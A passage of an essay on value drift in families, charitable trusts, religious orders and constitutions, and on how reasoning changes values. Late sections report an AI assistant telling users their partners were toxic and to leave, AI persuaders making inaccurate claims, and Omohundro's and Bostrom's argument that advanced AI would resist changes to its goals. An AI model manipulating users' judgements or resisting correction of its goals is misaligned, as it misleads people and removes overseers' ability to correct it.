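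Parents may also try harder to pass on some values than others. In a Pew Research Center poll, American parents said it was much more important for their children to be honest and hardworking than to share their parents' religion or politics. But 70% of white evangelical parents thought it very or extremely important that their children share their religious beliefs, compared with 8% of parents with no religion.

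Parents can have a lasting influence on how religious their children become, even as the content of the religion changes. In *Tracing the Religious Life Course in an American Baby-Boom Cohort*, Silverstein, Hwang and colleagues (2026) followed 385 people from their teens or twenties in 1971 into old age, and found that those with more religious parents became more religious. Yet research on religious families reported by the German science news service idw found that children never take on a religion in exactly the form their parents practised it. For example, a woman might go to the same church as her grandmother and say the same prayers, but not share her belief in hell.

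Even detailed attitudes can pass from parents to children. Dohmen and colleagues found that parents who were more cautious with money than with driving tended to have children with the same pattern, even after allowing for how cautious the children were in general. But the link was weak, like the others they measured, and a family's particular pattern would probably disappear within a few generations unless other people shared it. Broad values that a whole society teaches are much more likely to last.

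Nobody knows how many values have been lost, because the evidence comes mainly from things that left a trace. Researchers can study medieval antisemitism because chroniclers recorded which towns killed their Jews, and plough use because anthropologists recorded how people farmed. The large surveys of values are only a few decades old, and researchers wrote the questions about matters that people were still arguing over at the time.

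Suppose the people of a valley once thought it shameful to sell bread to a traveller instead of giving it away. They all agreed, so nobody wrote it down, and over two centuries of inns and markets their descendants stopped caring. No survey covers it, and no economist can look for its effects. Historians might find the price of bread in an innkeeper's accounts, but they would have no reason to suspect that charging for it had ever troubled anyone.

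## What happened when institutions tried to bind the future

Unlike the people of the bread-giving valley, founders of charities, religious orders and states often write their values down, and many also appoint people to enforce them. Historians can compare what a founder asked for with what happened. But failed charities leave few traces, so individual cases can show how a purpose gets lost but not how often.

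### What the law allows

Founders who want to bind the future usually set up a perpetual trust, which requires trustees to use property for a stated purpose forever. English common law allows this for charities but limits private gifts. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, a gift must take effect within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the donor made it. A man can leave his house to his grandchildren, but not to whichever of his descendants are alive in 300 years. Judges developed the rule to stop owners from controlling land indefinitely after their deaths. Many American states have since relaxed or abolished it.

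If a valid charitable purpose becomes impossible to carry out, a court can use cy-près, a power to redirect the gift to a purpose close to the original. In Victorian England, judges couldn't redirect a gift while the donor's instructions could still be carried out, however much the town around the charity had changed. Modern courts usually have more freedom.

The chocolate maker Milton Hershey founded a school in Pennsylvania in 1909 for poor white orphan boys. News From The States describes how the school used cy-près to adapt. The school began admitting African American boys in 1968, the children of single or divorced parents in 1976 and girls in 1977. It also switched from teaching farming and trades to preparing pupils for college. It still helps children who lack family support but has dropped most of Hershey's rules about which children to admit, so whether it has stayed close to his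 intention depends on which part of that intention one counts.

Staying close to its original purpose has also left the school with more money than it can use. It spends about $90,000 a year on each of its 2,100 pupils, or roughly $190 million in total, which is less than 1% of its endowment of more than $23 billion.

### Franklin's 200-year loans

In 1784, a French mathematician wrote a parody in which Benjamin Franklin favours leaving money to grow for centuries and then spending it on utopian projects. Franklin thanked him for the suggestion and adopted it, according to the *Investing to give report* (2020) from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. *Ben's Life and Will* explains that he overturned his own earlier instructions to do this, taking the money from a bequest for making a river navigable.

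The cities were to lend the money at 5% interest to young craftsmen setting up in business, as friends had once lent to Franklin. *Ben Franklin Trusts* (Carosa, 2017) reports that he expected each £1,000 fund to grow to £131,000 after a century at 5% compound interest. The cities could then spend most of the money on public works and leave the rest to grow for another hundred years.

Factories replaced many of the workshops, and suitable borrowers became scarce. Mental Floss' *200-year-old gift from Benjamin Franklin to Boston and Philadelphia* describes how the managers gradually loosened the rules, and more than 7,000 medical students received loans from the Boston fund between 1960 and 1990. According to Grunge's *Here's Who Inherited Benjamin Franklin's Money After He Died*, Massachusetts passed a law in 1958 to end the trust early and give all its money to a technical school, but a court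 stopped it.

By 1990, Franklin's trust for Boston held about $4.5 million and his trust for Philadelphia about $2 million. BenefitsPRO's *The tale of two trusts* (2017) calculates that Boston's fell nearly 33% short of his target and Philadelphia's almost 70%.

Franklin's money lasted much better than his instructions. If he valued craftsmen for their own sake, the managers abandoned his purpose. But his will, quoted in Billy Penn (2023), says he hoped to be useful after his death in "forming and advancing other young men", and lending to a medical student serves that aim quite well. The loans to craftsmen look like an instrumental value that stopped being useful.

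Franklin also left Boston a much smaller gift, £100 to pay for silver medals for outstanding pupils. The city's schools have awarded them since 1793, and the terms needed no reinterpretation because Boston has always had pupils.

### Henry Ford II's resignation

The Ford family set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 for "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare" (quoted in Automotive History's *May 8, 1956*). In the 1950s, Henry Ford's grandson, Henry Ford II, let people from outside the family become a majority of the board. He resigned as a trustee on 11 December 1976. In a letter quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Why Not Start a Charitable Foundation?* (2024), he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that it was hard to find any recognition of this in its work or in the universities it funded.

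Conservative critics of large foundations made Henry Ford II's resignation from the Ford Foundation their standard example of a foundation departing from its donor's intentions. Fleishman (2018) replies in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation* that a foundation can't depart from intentions its donor never stated. Ford had appointed the committee that wrote the foundation's mission and had played a large part in choosing the foundation's leaders. In a 1973 interview, he still praised the committee's report and blamed himself for losing control by enlarging the board.

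The critics' stronger example is a dispute over the Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit. According to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that monitors charities, Henry Ford II's brother Benson asked the foundation three times to help the hospital, and it refused. McGeorge Bundy, the foundation's president, told Henry Ford II that hospitals weren't part of the programme. Bundy eventually gave $100 million but said there would be no more. He clearly didn't share the family's attachment to the hospital, but he broke no written promise to them.

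The Ford Foundation therefore shows how an institution could lose a value, though it is weak evidence that one was lost. Trustees choose their successors and hire staff, and these newcomers bring their own views of what matters. The foundation's values can change this way without anyone breaking a rule, and the newcomers have no reason to undo the change. The letter had little effect on the staff. Stars and Stripes (1977) reported that they discussed it widely without reaching a consensus, and that many thought Ford should have stayed on the board and argued.

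The Ford Foundation later renewed its ties with the Ford family. By its own account, it put nearly $380 million into Detroit and related causes over about a decade, and in 2019 it appointed Henry Ford III as a trustee.

The charity evaluator GiveWell's post *How to get your values violated* (2007) argues that founders give up their values when they fund an organisation meant to last forever, because its third generation of staff will have no more in common with them than their dentist does. Fleishman answers that many of America's largest foundations show no such departure, but neither source counts how many foundations have kept to their founders' values and how many have not.

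### The Franciscans and poverty

In the Rule he wrote for his friars in 1223, Francis of Assisi told them to own nothing, even as a group, and to refuse money. Shortly before he died in 1226, he dictated a Testament forbidding them to add interpretations to the Rule or to ask the pope for privileges.

Within four years of Francis's death, the friars had asked the pope what the Rule meant. Gregory IX, who had been Francis's friend, decided that the Testament didn't bind them and allowed agents to handle money on their behalf. In 1245, Innocent IV declared that the papacy owned the goods the friars used, unless the donor had kept ownership. Friars could now live in large stone convents with good libraries while legally owning nothing.

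A minority, the Spirituals, objected that friars also had to live like poor men. The order's leaders and the papacy suppressed them, and in 1318 the authorities burned four of them at Marseille. Pope John XXII then attacked the legal arrangement. In 1322 he gave up papal ownership of most of the friars' goods, arguing that a person can't use something like bread without owning it. The following year, he declared it heretical to insist that Christ and the apostles had owned nothing.

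This case comes closest of these to the emulation critic's story of small steps. Each ruling solved a practical problem and left the words of the Rule in place. The order had grown from a dozen men to many thousands, and friars who preached and taught needed books and somewhere to keep them. Many of them probably still valued poverty but gave it less weight relative to learning and influence, a change Francis had tried to prevent.

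The Rule also helped people reverse the change, because friars who still wanted to be poor could read in it what Francis had asked for. Reformers called the Observants returned to a stricter life in the fourteenth century, and the Capuchins did so again in the 1520s. Digital error correction could preserve such a text even more exactly, but the friars already had the right words and were arguing about what obeying them required.

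### How the Amish keep their children

The Amish, a Christian group that began in Switzerland and Alsace in 1693, try to preserve a humble life separate from the wider world. Each congregation agrees on a set of rules, the Ordnung, on matters such as clothing and technology. Children speak a German dialect at home and usually leave school at about 14. As young adults, they choose whether to be baptised, and members shun people who break their baptismal vows.

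About 85% of young Amish people in North America join the church, and the strictest groups generally keep a larger share. Most studies find that children's values only weakly resemble their parents', so this is far more than one would expect. But an Amish child's neighbours, teachers and friends mostly teach the same things as the parents, and leaving means losing nearly everyone they know.

With 85% retention, a line of descent has about a 44% chance (0.85⁵) of staying Amish for five generations, assuming nobody who leaves comes back. The community can still grow quickly. If couples have six children on average, each generation is 0.85 × 3, or 2.55, times as large as the last, and the population grows about a hundredfold in five generations. The actual population has risen from roughly 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000.

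People who dislike Amish rules are the most likely to leave, and this selection helps keep the community's values stable and in line with its founders' purpose. A high retention rate is therefore weak evidence that an Amish upbringing could preserve the values of people who were unable to leave.

The rules themselves change. Many congregations now allow some use of telephones and solar panels, and in many settlements most men no longer farm. These may be changes of method that leave humility and separateness intact, or they may be early signs of a larger shift, and counting who joins can't show which.

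The 85% figure also leaves out Amish communities that no longer exist. In the second half of the nineteenth century, American congregations split over how far to adapt, and about two thirds of the Amish took the more liberal side. Most of those eventually merged with the Mennonites, a related but less strict church. Europe's last Amish congregation did the same in 1937.

### A clause that nobody may amend

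West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, forbids any majority from passing amendments that affect certain principles, including human dignity and democracy. The drafters included this ban, Article 79(3), because they remembered that the Nazis had used legal procedures to dismantle democracy. It is often called the eternity clause.

The eternity clause is still in force, and the Federal Constitutional Court decides what it means. In 1970, the court considered an amendment that let the state tap people's telephones without telling them or letting them challenge it in court. Five judges upheld the amendment, and three said it violated the clause. The majority reasoned that the clause prevents parliament from abandoning the protected principles altogether, but not from modifying them for good reason.

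Ideas about what these principles require have also changed. In 1957, when the promise of human dignity was already in force, the court upheld a law that sent men to prison for having sex with each other. In 2017, parliament opened marriage to same-sex couples. Germans may have come to understand better what dignity had always required, or to value something that many of the constitution's drafters did not.

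Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nonprofits should adjust their founding missions to face modern issues* compares charities' founding missions with constitutions and describes a similar dispute among American lawyers. Justice Antonin Scalia thought that people who want a constitution to mean something new should amend it. His opponents thought its principles were valuable because later generations could apply them afresh. The eternity clause forbids amending the principles it protects, so interpretation is the only way to give them new meaning. The clause also can't restrain anyone powerful enough to throw out the whole constitution.

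### Putting a yearly rate on drift

Donors who want their money to do good in the distant future have tried to estimate how often such plans fail. The economist Philip Trammell took what he called a cursory look at foundations and other institutions from the past thousand years. For those that had fairly well-defined values and were meant to last, he tentatively estimated a combined rate of value drift and confiscation of 0.5% a year, as Dickens (2020) reports in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*. Hoeijmakers, who was studying long-term investment funds for Founders Pledge, guessed 2% a year for drift alone in *The case for investing to give later* (2020). That guess assumed a committed donor with a well-designed legal arrangement, and Hoeijmakers stressed that it was very uncertain. About 4% of American nonprofits close or disappear each year, for many different reasons.

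Small differences between these rates have large effects. If each commitment has a 2% chance of being abandoned each year, about 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰) will survive a century.

| Yearly chance of abandonment | Intact after 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 82% | 13% | 2 in a billion |
| 4% | 66% | 1.7% | practically none |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically none |

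The table assumes that every commitment faces the same risk every year. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, Trammell points out that uncertainty about the rate raises the expected chance of survival. Suppose half of all trusts have a yearly risk of 0.5% and the other half 3.5%. The average is still 2%, but about 32% survive a century instead of 13%, and nearly all the survivors are from the safer half. This helps a donor only if some kinds of trust are that safe.

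The writer gwern, in *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, doubts that any philanthropies are permanent. Nearly all temples, monasteries and waqfs (Islamic charitable endowments) were supposed to last forever, and very few have. Trammell replies that they didn't fail independently. If a billion waqfs lie in the path of one conqueror, their destruction is more like one failure than a billion. For example, England's parliament abolished more than 2,000 chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead, with a single law in 1547.

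Trammell is right that we know less about the yearly failure rate than the number of failures suggests. But a donor still has to worry about conquest, and founding more trusts in the same country offers little protection against it. We also learn little about values from most of these failures, because a monk whose monastery burns down may keep the same beliefs.

Scholars can list nearly all national constitutions, including those that failed, so the problem of missing failures is small here. The political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that about half of those written since 1789 had ended within roughly twenty years, a rate of about 3.5% a year. However, a new constitution may keep most of the old one's principles.

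The figures for individuals come mainly from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. In *Empirical data on value drift*, Savoie (2018) judged that only 17 of 38 people he knew who had been giving away a large part of their income or time were still doing so after five years. This implies a loss of about 15% a year, but with such a small sample the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 22%. Dickens also mentions an analysis of the movement's own surveys, in which about 60% of people remained after four or five years, and settles on roughly 10% a year. Someone who looked up the 17 founders of the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that about three quarters were still highly dedicated after six and a half years, which implies a loss of about 4% a year.

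None of these is a random sample, and people who have lost interest are less likely to fill in a survey. Leaving the movement or giving less money also doesn't prove that someone's terminal values have changed. Savoie found that many people drifted after starting a job, moving to another city or having children. A new mother who stops donating may care about strangers as much as before but have less to spare. Most of the people Savoie spoke to had been very confident that they would stay altruistic, so even if their values didn't change, they misjudged what they would do. Dropout probably slows with time, because the least committed leave early. If so, extending a 10% rate over a lifetime would exaggerate the losses.

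Founders Pledge went ahead with a fund. In an early plan (Founders Pledge, 2020), it proposed to fix only a moral objective in law, the greatest benefit to all sentient beings wherever and whenever they live, and to leave everything else to carefully chosen trustees. This avoids Franklin's difficulty, because the world is unlikely to run out of sentient beings to help. But the objective is nearly as broad as the Ford Foundation's, so how the fund is used depends almost entirely on who the trustees are and whom they choose to replace them.

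Its research concluded that whether funds and values persist mattered less than investment returns or the chance to learn about better causes. But it modeled a ten-year investment, and over ten years even a 2% yearly loss leaves 82% of commitments intact. The conclusion is much less reassuring for a fund that might run for 500 years. After three years, the fund held about £2 million, according to Founders Pledge's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season*.

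Other donors have limited how long their foundations will last. The industrialist John M. Olin, alarmed by Henry Ford II's resignation, told his trustees to spend everything within their working lifetimes. The Gates Foundation plans to close on 31 December 2045, about twenty years after Bill Gates announced the date. If a foundation has a 2% chance of losing its purpose each year, that purpose has about a 67% chance of surviving for twenty years and a 13% chance of surviving for a century. But a closed foundation can't respond to problems that nobody foresaw.

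## Whether careful reasoning keeps values or changes them

The popes who reinterpreted Francis's Rule gave careful reasons for their rulings, as did the judges who let the West German state tap telephones. It is hard to tell from history whether this reasoning protected the original values or weakened them. Psychologists can test this more directly, by asking people what they value, getting them to think about it and then asking again. If human-level analysis preserves values, it should correct people's mistakes about facts and methods but leave their terminal values alone.

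### Asking people for their reasons

In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire studied beliefs that nearly everyone holds but few people have questioned or thought about the reasons for, such as the belief that they should brush their teeth every day. He called these beliefs cultural truisms, and found that a paragraph or two of argument could turn people against them. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, tested whether values are truisms too.

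In Maio and Olson's first experiment, participants analysed their reasons for holding particular values, and their ratings of those values changed. Maio and Olson had predicted this because they thought that looking for reasons would change the minds only of people who lacked well-developed ones. In the second experiment, they gave some participants arguments supporting the values, and analysing reasons changed the ratings only of those who hadn't been given the arguments. The third experiment found the effect in people with a range of personalities.

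In *Values with Greg Maio*, an Opinion Science podcast interview, Maio describes the reasons people gave for why helping others was important. They said that people should help others, or that God or their family said so. Some added that others might help them in return, then wondered which came first and got confused.

People can care deeply about a value without being able to justify it. In Maio's data, the importance people gave to a value closely matched their feelings about it but was much less related to the reasons they listed. Frost (2006), in a thesis on how people use values, reports Maio and Olson's view that values get their importance from these feelings and from people's memories of acting on those values. Children also learn values as absolutes, without much argument.

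Looking for reasons can mislead people about what they like. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) asked some students to analyse why they liked or disliked each of several posters, then let all the students choose one to take home. Those who had analysed their reasons tended to choose different posters from the rest, and were less happy with their choices a few weeks later. Wilson and colleagues suggested that people often don't know why they feel as they do, so they settle on whatever reasons are easiest to put into words.

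Other kinds of reflection seem to work better. Hixon and Swann (1993), in *When Does Introspection Bear Fruit?*, found that people who had time to think about themselves gave self-descriptions that better matched their friends' descriptions of them. Thinking about what they were like helped, but thinking about why they were like that did not.

Maio later wrote a two-page attack on equality, expecting it to have little effect because people were so attached to the value. As he remembers it, the attack changed their ratings by 30% to 50%. Ratings hardly changed among people who had practised defending equality beforehand. Maio didn't follow up with the participants, so the change may have been brief. According to the review *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, the experimental evidence that interventions can change values is preliminary.

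Suppose a woman rates equality at 9 out of 10, spends ten minutes writing down her reasons and then rates it at 7. She may have corrected a mistake, perhaps by realising that she minds poverty rather than inequality. She may never have had a settled view, in which case both numbers were guesses. Or she may have cared deeply about equality and talked herself out of it because she could think of only weak reasons.

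Researchers could learn more by asking for her rating several times before the exercise, since her answers would vary if her view were unsettled. They could also give similar people the same arguments in a different order. People who are correcting a mistake should reach similar ratings whatever the order. Months later, researchers could explain to her exactly what had changed her rating and ask whether she wanted to keep the new one.

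Maio and Olson's second experiment is a partial test of this kind. Whether people changed their ratings depended on whether they had just been given arguments, which is hard to explain if they were discovering real mistakes. In the third experiment, analysing reasons also made value ratings worse at predicting related attitudes, though only among people who readily adjust their behaviour to suit the people around them. For this group, at least, analysis probably made the ratings less accurate.

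### Arguing for the other side

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

The questionnaire was on a clipboard, with a slip of paper lightly glued over some of the statements. When participants turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed in place, so a man who had strongly agreed that governments must not monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that they may.

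The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them. Participants noticed just under half of the reversals, even counting those they mentioned only when the researchers explained the trick. About 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

Participants were more likely to notice a reversal if their rating had been extreme, but they still missed about a third of the reversals when they had chosen 1 or 9. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no more likely to notice one than anyone else.

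Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that these people had no real opinions to begin with, because that would mean half the Swedish population had no view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They suggest that some flexibility may be sensible on a subject as complicated as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The marks on the page were also the participants' own, which looked like excellent evidence of their opinions.

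The experiment matters more for value drift if the new opinions last. In a later study, Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of people's answers to political questions, then asked the questions again a week later. People's opinions had moved towards the false answers, and had moved considerably more if they had given arguments for those answers than if they had only confirmed them.

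This is some of the best evidence that reasoning can move people's opinions arbitrarily. The change began with a doctored form, and giving reasons made it larger. People's earlier selves would probably not accept such a change if they learned how it came about.

Researchers call the failure to notice such a swap choice blindness. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) says that it has been replicated in a variety of domains. However, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no resulting change in voting intentions in Argentina, in contrast to earlier Swedish results. Participants were also less confident about reversed answers than about genuine ones, even when they hadn't noticed the reversal, so some trace of the original opinion had apparently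 survived.

### Whether experts do better

Passers-by in a park may not have thought much about ethics, so professional philosophers are a fairer test of careful reasoning. Many have spent years on the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle is about to kill five people. In one version, someone can flip a switch to send it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one person instead. In another, someone can save the five by pushing a hiker into its path.

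*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order in which philosophers read moral cases influenced their judgements about as much as it influenced other people's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to remove the effect in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, which compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 academics from other fields.

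Among all respondents who read both the switch and push cases, 24% of those who read the switch case first rated the two as morally equivalent, compared with 45% of those who read the push case first. The order must therefore have affected the answers of at least 21 in every 100 people. The true figure could be higher, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

Philosophers shifted about as much as the other academics, including philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had a stable opinion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the respondents to reflect on each case and consider different ways of describing it. They took about twice as long to answer, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. But they typically spent only a minute or two on each case, so the result is weak evidence about what a month of thought could do.

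The wording of a case mattered even more. In one example, respondents chose between saving 200 of 800 people for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving them all. Among philosophers, 32% gambled when the options gave the number of people who would live, compared with 79% when they gave the number who would die.

*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later research has confirmed the order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still suspect that some philosophers are expert enough to avoid them, but have found no evidence of this.

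Both groups read the same cases and reached different conclusions, so the order of the cases can't have corrected everyone's mistakes. Order changed the average rating of the switch case by a full point on a seven-point scale, but changed that of the push case by only 0.3 points. People seem to have been fairly sure that pushing the hiker was bad and less sure about the switch, so they adjusted their judgement of the switch to match.

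This looks more like an unsettled detail than a lost value. A philosopher who wavers about the switch still wants to save the five people and doesn't want to kill the one. She varies in how she weighs the two against each other, though weights are just the sort of detail that people can't preserve, according to the 2010 claim.

### Fitting principles to judgements

In the method John Rawls called "reflective equilibrium", a person starts with moral judgements they feel fairly sure of and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, they revise whichever they hold less firmly. They continue until their principles and judgements fit together.

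Suppose someone believes that pushing the hiker is wrong, that flipping the switch is right, and that the two acts are morally alike. These beliefs cannot all be true, but giving up any one of them makes the other two consistent, so the person could resolve the conflict in three ways. Ten independent conflicts like this one would give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible endpoints.

If it is always clear which of the three beliefs a person holds least firmly, they can reach only one of these endpoints. But people may hold their judgement of a case more firmly if they consider that case first. If so, identical twins who read the same philosophy books in a different order could end up with different sets of moral principles, both consistent.

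The order in which people read cases clearly affects their judgements about them, but there is only mixed evidence that it affects the principles they draw from them. In their first study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers about the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. Of those who read the switch case first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read the push case first. In the larger study the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect had disappeared.

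Defenders of reflective equilibrium can also reply that a thorough search covers hundreds of cases, along with rival theories and facts about the world, so the first case should matter less and less. This is plausible if later cases can still overturn early conclusions, but less so if people interpret those cases using principles they have already adopted.

The critic in the emulation thread would think it bad enough that someone could follow this method carefully and reach the wrong endpoint without noticing. But if several endpoints fit a person's starting beliefs equally well, that person may never have had a single exact preference to lose, as the defender of emulation suspected. This doesn't settle whether people from different cultures would end up agreeing.

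### Reasoning together

Other people can notice mistakes that a lone thinker misses. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, researchers survey a random sample of the public, then bring them together for a few days. Participants read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups with a moderator and question experts who disagree with one another, then answer the survey again.

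The changes can be large. In the late 1990s, Texas electricity companies used deliberative polls to consult their customers, and the share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats became somewhat less enthusiastic about expensive new programmes, and on the most divisive proposals the two parties generally moved towards each other. A control group that hadn't attended showed no comparable change.

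A year later, the participants still voted differently from the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a lasting increase in political engagement, so the difference is weaker evidence that the new opinions on particular policies lasted.

Much of this change looks like learning. In several polls, Fishkin and colleagues found that people who learned the most facts tended to change their views the most. A Texan who learns that wind power would add only a little to her bill can decide to pay for it without caring more about clean air than she did before. Most questions in deliberative polls are about policies, so people's answers can change a lot even if their terminal values change little or not at all.

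The people someone reasons with also affect how their views change. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had people in two Colorado cities discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups of their neighbours. Groups in liberal Boulder became more liberal, groups in conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative, and members of each group came to agree with one another more. This shows that sincere discussion can push people further apart, though it doesn't refute Fishkin, because the groups had no briefing papers or moderators. If the questions they discussed have true answers, people in at least one of the cities must have been moving away from them.

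Researchers could test whether a deliberative poll corrects mistakes by running it several times with different briefing papers, moderators and mixes of participants. If everyone ended up with similar views, that would be good evidence of learning. If the results depended on who wrote the papers, a change of opinion would be weak evidence of what the participants valued.

### Redesigning a culture by argument

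Robin Hanson, who fears that weak selection is letting modern culture decay, thinks people overreach when they use reason to redesign the basic norms of a very large culture. A firm that changes how it pays its staff may see the results within a year or two and can look at what happened to its rivals, but a civilisation that changes its norms about marriage may have to wait several generations and has few other civilisations for comparison. Hanson thinks people still argue about such norms with great confidence, either assuming that the changes they favour will help their society last or not much caring whether they do.

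One reader agreed that there are limits to reason but blamed poor conditions for debate. The reader argued that some people do think modestly and well about the long-term effects of social change, but that they lose out in the competition for attention. The reader thought political leaders were better at this a century or two ago, because their speeches gave more attention to long-term consequences. Hanson doubted that debate had ever been better.

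Another reader thought people had the right arguments and ignored them. For example, the American campaigner Anthony Comstock warned in the 1870s that contraception would reduce the birth rate. Hanson answered that a few correct predictions don't make reason reliable. He is right, because we would also have to count the confident predictions that failed.

A third reader objected that Hanson was himself using reason to decide which norms would help a culture survive. Hanson replied that he only needed to reason about the process, such as how much cultures vary and how strongly selection acts on them. The distinction is fair, but there is much the same shortage of data for his conclusions about the process, because nobody has watched a worldwide culture drift before.

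People do change their minds in deliberative polls, where they have good information and civil opponents, which gives some support to the reader who blamed poor conditions. But the polls can't show that participants foresee a norm's consequences fifty years ahead, which is where Hanson thinks reason fails. A mistake about consequences isn't itself value drift, though living under a misjudged norm for long enough may change what people care about.

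### Reasoning with a chatbot

AI may influence culture by selecting which ideas spread, and chatbots also take part in people's private reasoning about right and wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They used one AI model to discard irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work, and a more capable one to rate the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for distorting the user's value judgements. A conversation counted as moderate if the user regularly treated the AI as the judge of right and wrong, for example by asking it whether they were a good person, and as severe if the user systematically handed over their moral judgement. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within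 one level of a human rater's, though this is a lenient test when there are only four levels.

Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. For a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 cases a day. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

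In a typical severe case, a user repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong or whether their partner was manipulating them. The AI called the partner toxic or narcissistic and told the user to leave. Users rarely pushed back. They also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion favorably more often than usual, so a company that trained its AI to please people in the short term might encourage more such conversations.

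Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably departed from their own values. But they could detect this only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed might not regret anything. They did find people who regretted sending messages the AI had written for them and said things like "it wasn't me".

People can ask for a moral opinion without giving up their own. A woman who has lost confidence in her judgement might ask a friend whether her husband treats her badly, and the friend's answer may remind her of what she has always thought a marriage should be. A chatbot could do the same for her, or it could replace her standards with its own. The transcript might look the same either way, because it doesn't record what she valued beforehand.

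Experimenters can record people's views before anyone tries to change them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, many of whom talked to an AI model set up to persuade them on a political issue. On average, a conversation moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained, which would leave between 3 and 4 points of a 9-point shift.

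So opinions partly return to where they were, as one would expect if most adults have settled dispositions, but some of the change from a single short conversation lasts at least a month. The experiments measured opinions about policies, so they don't show whether anyone's terminal values changed. They also don't show what would happen to someone who talked to the same chatbot every day for years.

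The AI models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Some participants therefore changed their minds because of true claims and others because of false ones, and it probably felt much the same to both groups. Researchers could tell the two groups apart by showing participants which claims were false and asking for their opinions again.

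## Changing one's own mind, and technical means of holding values fixed

People rarely know beforehand how a conversation will change them. If they did, they could decide whether they wanted the change, and they would have to decide using the values they already had. So anyone who can foresee and control changes in their own mind has a reason to keep their terminal values as they are.

### Refusing the pill

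*Preference stability*, an article on LessWrong, illustrates this with Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. He refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he expects that he would then murder people, and he now thinks that would be terrible. He might be delighted with the pill after taking it, but he gives that no weight when deciding.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems will tend to protect their goals in the same way unless their designers prevent it. He imagines an arsonist altering a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The altered agent would destroy its own library, so the original would go to great lengths to avoid the alteration. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists even a change that would only add a desire to play draughts, because it would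 then play less chess.

The argument applies only to terminal values, which Bostrom (2012) calls final goals in *The Superintelligent Will*. An intelligent agent is willing to change its instrumental values when it learns something, so the woman who studied economics had no reason to avoid the course.

Bostrom also describes situations in which an agent would change its final goals on purpose. For example, it may come to value promise-keeping for its own sake so that trading partners who can inspect its mind will trust it. It may want to please people who care what its goals are, or it may already want to become more compassionate. It may also delete a part of its goals that takes up a lot of storage and hardly ever affects a decision. Self-Aware Systems adds that a very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated one might give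 up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In each case the change serves the goals the agent already has.

Bostrom notes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. Gandhi can easily refuse the pill because he knows what he values, what the pill does and when someone is offering it. The man who stopped caring about honesty after ten years in a crooked office had no such knowledge of his values or of what was changing them.

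### A million dollars a pill

Gandhi would refuse the murder pill even for $1 million. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander (2012) asks what Gandhi would do if the pill made him only 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to kill anybody and $1 million given to charity could save lives, but he then gets the same offer again.

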